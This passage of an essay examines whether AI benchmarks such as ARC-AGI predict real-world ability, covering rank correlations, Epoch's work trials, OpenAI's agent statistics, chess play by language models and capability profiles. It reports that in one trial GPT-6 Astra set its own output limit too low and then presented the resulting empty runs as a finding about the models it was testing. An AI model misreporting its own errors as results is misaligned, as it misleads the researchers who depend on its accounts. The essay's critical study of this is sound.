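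People who, like McDermott, care more about results than methods can reply that a bad rule will eventually give wrong answers. With enough new problems, testers can catch such a rule without judging whether it looks human. Gemini's rule, for example, failed on its first test grid. Astra's success on 55 private games is difficult to explain by accidental patterns in a few examples.

It is hard to know how many new problems are enough. In another ConceptARC task, where the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, Claude got the right answer with a rule that counted how often each colour appeared and chose from the rarest. A short exam works for people because they tend to misunderstand an idea in familiar ways, and examiners know which questions will expose those misunderstandings. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues made this argument in 2025, using the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases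 where a machine passes the exam but lacks the concept. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is similar, because ordinary games against strong players seldom revealed it.

Test results can show whether a model generalises if the new problems vary details that a person would ignore, for example by replacing digits with punctuation marks or scrambling the alphabet in letter-string puzzles. If a model's score stays the same through many such changes, its reliability depends little on whether its concepts resemble ours. The resemblance may still matter to someone who has to check the model's work. A person can easily check the rule "Remove the top and bottom objects" at a glance, but not a rule that sorts shapes by size and colour number, even when it gives the right answer.

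## Does a high score carry over to other work?

Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory led to no other work for the machine. GPT-6 Astra, which passed ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, can do much more. OpenAI lists updating customer records, analysing scientific data and testing software, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On this comparison, people who expected the puzzles to be a better sign of wider ability than chess were right.

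But OpenAI trained Astra for many kinds of work, and other systems have done well on the puzzles without such training. A small network built only for the puzzles and entered in the 2026 competition scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than any commercial model of May 2025, although those models could also write letters and computer programs. We can therefore infer little from a score about a system's other abilities unless we also know what kind of system it is.

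### Did the ARC tests give early warning?

ARC Prize claims that its tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models, and later of coding agents, before other tests did. Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct software with little supervision. If so, the tests are useful for noticing changes in AI, even if they cannot measure general ability.

Reasoning models have a mixed record of carrying high scores over to other work. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. On ARC's public puzzles, the preview version of o1 scored about 21%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The improvement from reasoning models therefore appeared on the mathematics exam three months before o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1.

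Coding agents did well on software tests before they did well on abstract-reasoning puzzles. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 could fix 72.5% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. At the time, no commercial model had reached 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-1 more plausibly avoided false alarms. Between 2020 and early 2024, language models improved enormously on school and professional exams but still did badly on ARC. Their low ARC scores correctly suggested that larger models of the same kind would not be enough to solve unfamiliar puzzles, which someone looking only at exam results could have missed.

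GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. ARC Prize described Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, rose much less, from 162 points for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 166 for Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. When Epoch introduced the index in 2025, GPT-5 had 150 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months before GPT-5, had 130. At that rate, four points is about three months of progress, and Astra came out two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was a real advance, but most of the apparent leap was specific to ARC-AGI-3 and its memory software.

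### What a correlation can show

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. One simple version compares only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other, and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The rank correlation between two tests is 1 when both put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

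On ARC Prize's leaderboard, 19 entries from July to November 2026 have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Their squared differences in rank add up to 130.5, so

*ρ* = 1 − (6 × 130.5) / (19 × 360) ≈ 0.89

Scores on the puzzles and the games are strongly correlated, but a model's score on one can be a poor guide to its score on the other. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%. Different memory software probably explains part of the gap in their game scores. Among the ten entries that scored below 89% on ARC-AGI-2, the correlation falls to 0.56, so much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the largest new models and the rest.

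Puzzle scores can rise along with scores on other work, such as programming, even if solving puzzles contributes nothing to that work. Newer models usually have more computing, better data and better training methods, so they improve at many things at once. Comparing models released at about the same time reduces this problem, and their order often changes from one test to another. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-2 by 95.0% to 90.0% and set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but Fable 5.1 led on Epoch's software index by 167 to 164.

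Epoch AI (2025) looked for patterns across many benchmarks and found that general capability accounted for much of the variation in scores. It also found a second pattern, in which models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. It called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it so strongly. Two models with the same general capability can therefore be good at different jobs.

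A correlation also applies only to systems like those it was measured on. Yi-Chia Chen's program, which won the 2026 competition, did about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as Claude Fable 5. But Chen built it for the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to match Fable 5 at office work.

### Trying the models on real work

Epoch AI's researchers have tested the link between scores and work more directly, by giving models tasks from their own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that benchmarks mostly track what is easy to measure, and that testers should give up some rigour to learn about realistic work. When its author, Anson Ho, tried this in February 2026, the models failed every task.

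In a larger trial that autumn, the group gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders listed what they would require of an employee on each task and counted how many of these requirements each model met. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

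The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

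The researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it made the remaining set of tasks harder, so the trial's average understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

In November the group tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored two points higher on ARC-AGI-2. Neither the index nor the puzzles would have predicted the 17-point gap on the work tasks.

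Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters because an agent working alone has to judge when its work is good enough.

A model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work, because one serious fault can spoil a whole report. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with an independent probability of 0.82. It meets all ten only 14% of the time. To do so half the time, it would need a probability of about 0.93 on each. Real faults are not independent, but the example shows why usefulness can rise suddenly after scores have improved for a long time.

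These results are good evidence of a gap between solving puzzles and doing skilled research, but weaker evidence that the models lack general ability. ARC compares the models with untrained people, who would also fail most of Epoch's tasks. The study also covers only one small organisation, whose own staff set the standard. Comparing the models with a capable new employee, who learns from corrections over several months, would be more informative.

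### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more evidence from daily use, because its researchers give agents large numbers of tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without help. The figures below appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
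| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages include very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's own model had already passed ARC-AGI-3 by October, but success at learning its 55 small games had not made OpenAI's agents reliable at half a day's work.

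The rise since March is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. The figures also cover only work that someone thought worth giving to an agent, which probably makes the success rate higher than it would be for all research.

The researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. In interviews, some criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

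Results are also uneven in other evaluations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. Nearly three months earlier, the newsletter Latent Space had tried GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and called it one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. The two verdicts concern different versions and different work, and a demanding benchmark can reveal faults that early testers miss.

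### How well do language models play chess and Go?

The models that now solve ARC puzzles play chess poorly, according to published results from 2025 and the first half of 2026. If skill carried over freely, they should play excellent chess. Their training text covers openings, endgames and famous matches, and chess takes far less knowledge of the world than office work.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, the competition website, started Game Arena in August 2025 to let language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues that games are useful benchmarks because they give clear results and get harder as the opponents improve. It also concedes that specialised programs would beat every leading language model. When Demis Hassabis announced the project, he warned that language models played games "not very well atm" (quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At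 Chess?*).

OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. The main ranking used more than 40 games for each pair of models. According to Chessdom, the models received the positions as text, with no tools and no help checking whether their moves were legal. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says their reasoning used ideas such as king safety and pawn structure, and compares their selective approach with human play. Deep Blue's evaluation function had also included those two ideas. The language models played more like people than Deep Blue did, but they played badly, far below its level.

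Ratings against other language models don't show how well a model plays in absolute terms. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of results from July, rates the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1,149, about the level of a casual player. If its scale matched the one for people, the model would score about one point in 425 games against a master rated 2,200. The same summary scores legal play by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915. Claude Fable 5, which had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 the month before, scored 0.764, so up to 24% of its games may have contained an illegal move.

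Chess ability has not risen steadily with general ability either. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much weaker model in most respects, played at a rating of about 1,750. The rating scales differ, but the result suggests that a model's training and the way the game is presented to it greatly affect how well it plays. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the July ratings and may play much better.

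A language model can play chess at grandmaster level when it is combined with a chess network. Researchers at Princeton University combined a small language model with the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2,697 for the combined system, Queen. Without the chess network, the system was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen can explain its moves in words, but its playing strength comes from the chess network.

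A coding agent could probably write an alpha-beta search program to choose its chess moves, and the program would play far better than the model alone. Testers should allow this only if they want to know whether the model can get good chess played by any means, rather than whether it can play chess itself.

There is much less evidence for Go. Google said in 2025 that it planned to add Go, but the games it announced in February 2026 were poker and Werewolf, a game of deception. A Go board has 361 points, and a language model that receives it as text must track which stones are connected and which groups have room to survive. The chess results give no reason to expect strong play without special training or tools.

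The models have done better in Slay the Spire, a newer commercial strategy game played with cards. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The cards have written descriptions, so reasoning in words may help more there than in chess.

### Replacing one threshold with a profile

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, has called the newest systems "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he found that Claude Fable 5.2 was often as good as an expert at work on a computer but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If abilities are this uneven, testers could measure each one separately and publish a profile instead of setting a single pass mark.

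*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It proposes a profile of scores in ten areas, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, vision and the storage of long-term memories. Each area is worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Only one area covers reasoning about new problems, so a perfect score on puzzles like ARC could add at most 10 percentage points.

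GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. This doesn't show in the total, which adds the scores for each area, so a strength can make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 zero overall. Neither rule is obviously right, since a person who cannot form new memories can still be highly intelligent but could not do most jobs without help.

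The ten areas come from studies of how people's test scores vary together, and machines' abilities need not divide up in the same way. Software can also supply some abilities that a model lacks. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, so testers have to decide whether to count memory as part of the model or part of the software around it.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. They then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as a chess player is expected to score half the points against an opponent with the same Elo rating.

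Researchers can predict how a model will do on a new task by comparing the task's demands with a profile of the model's abilities. These predictions can turn out wrong, so the method is easier to test than a claim that a puzzle measures general intelligence. But a language model rates the demands, and the scales can leave out an ability that matters in practice. In Epoch's trial, Astra could write code and analyse data, but it mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. A profile would have predicted that failure only if one of its scales had measured whether a model detects its own mistakes.
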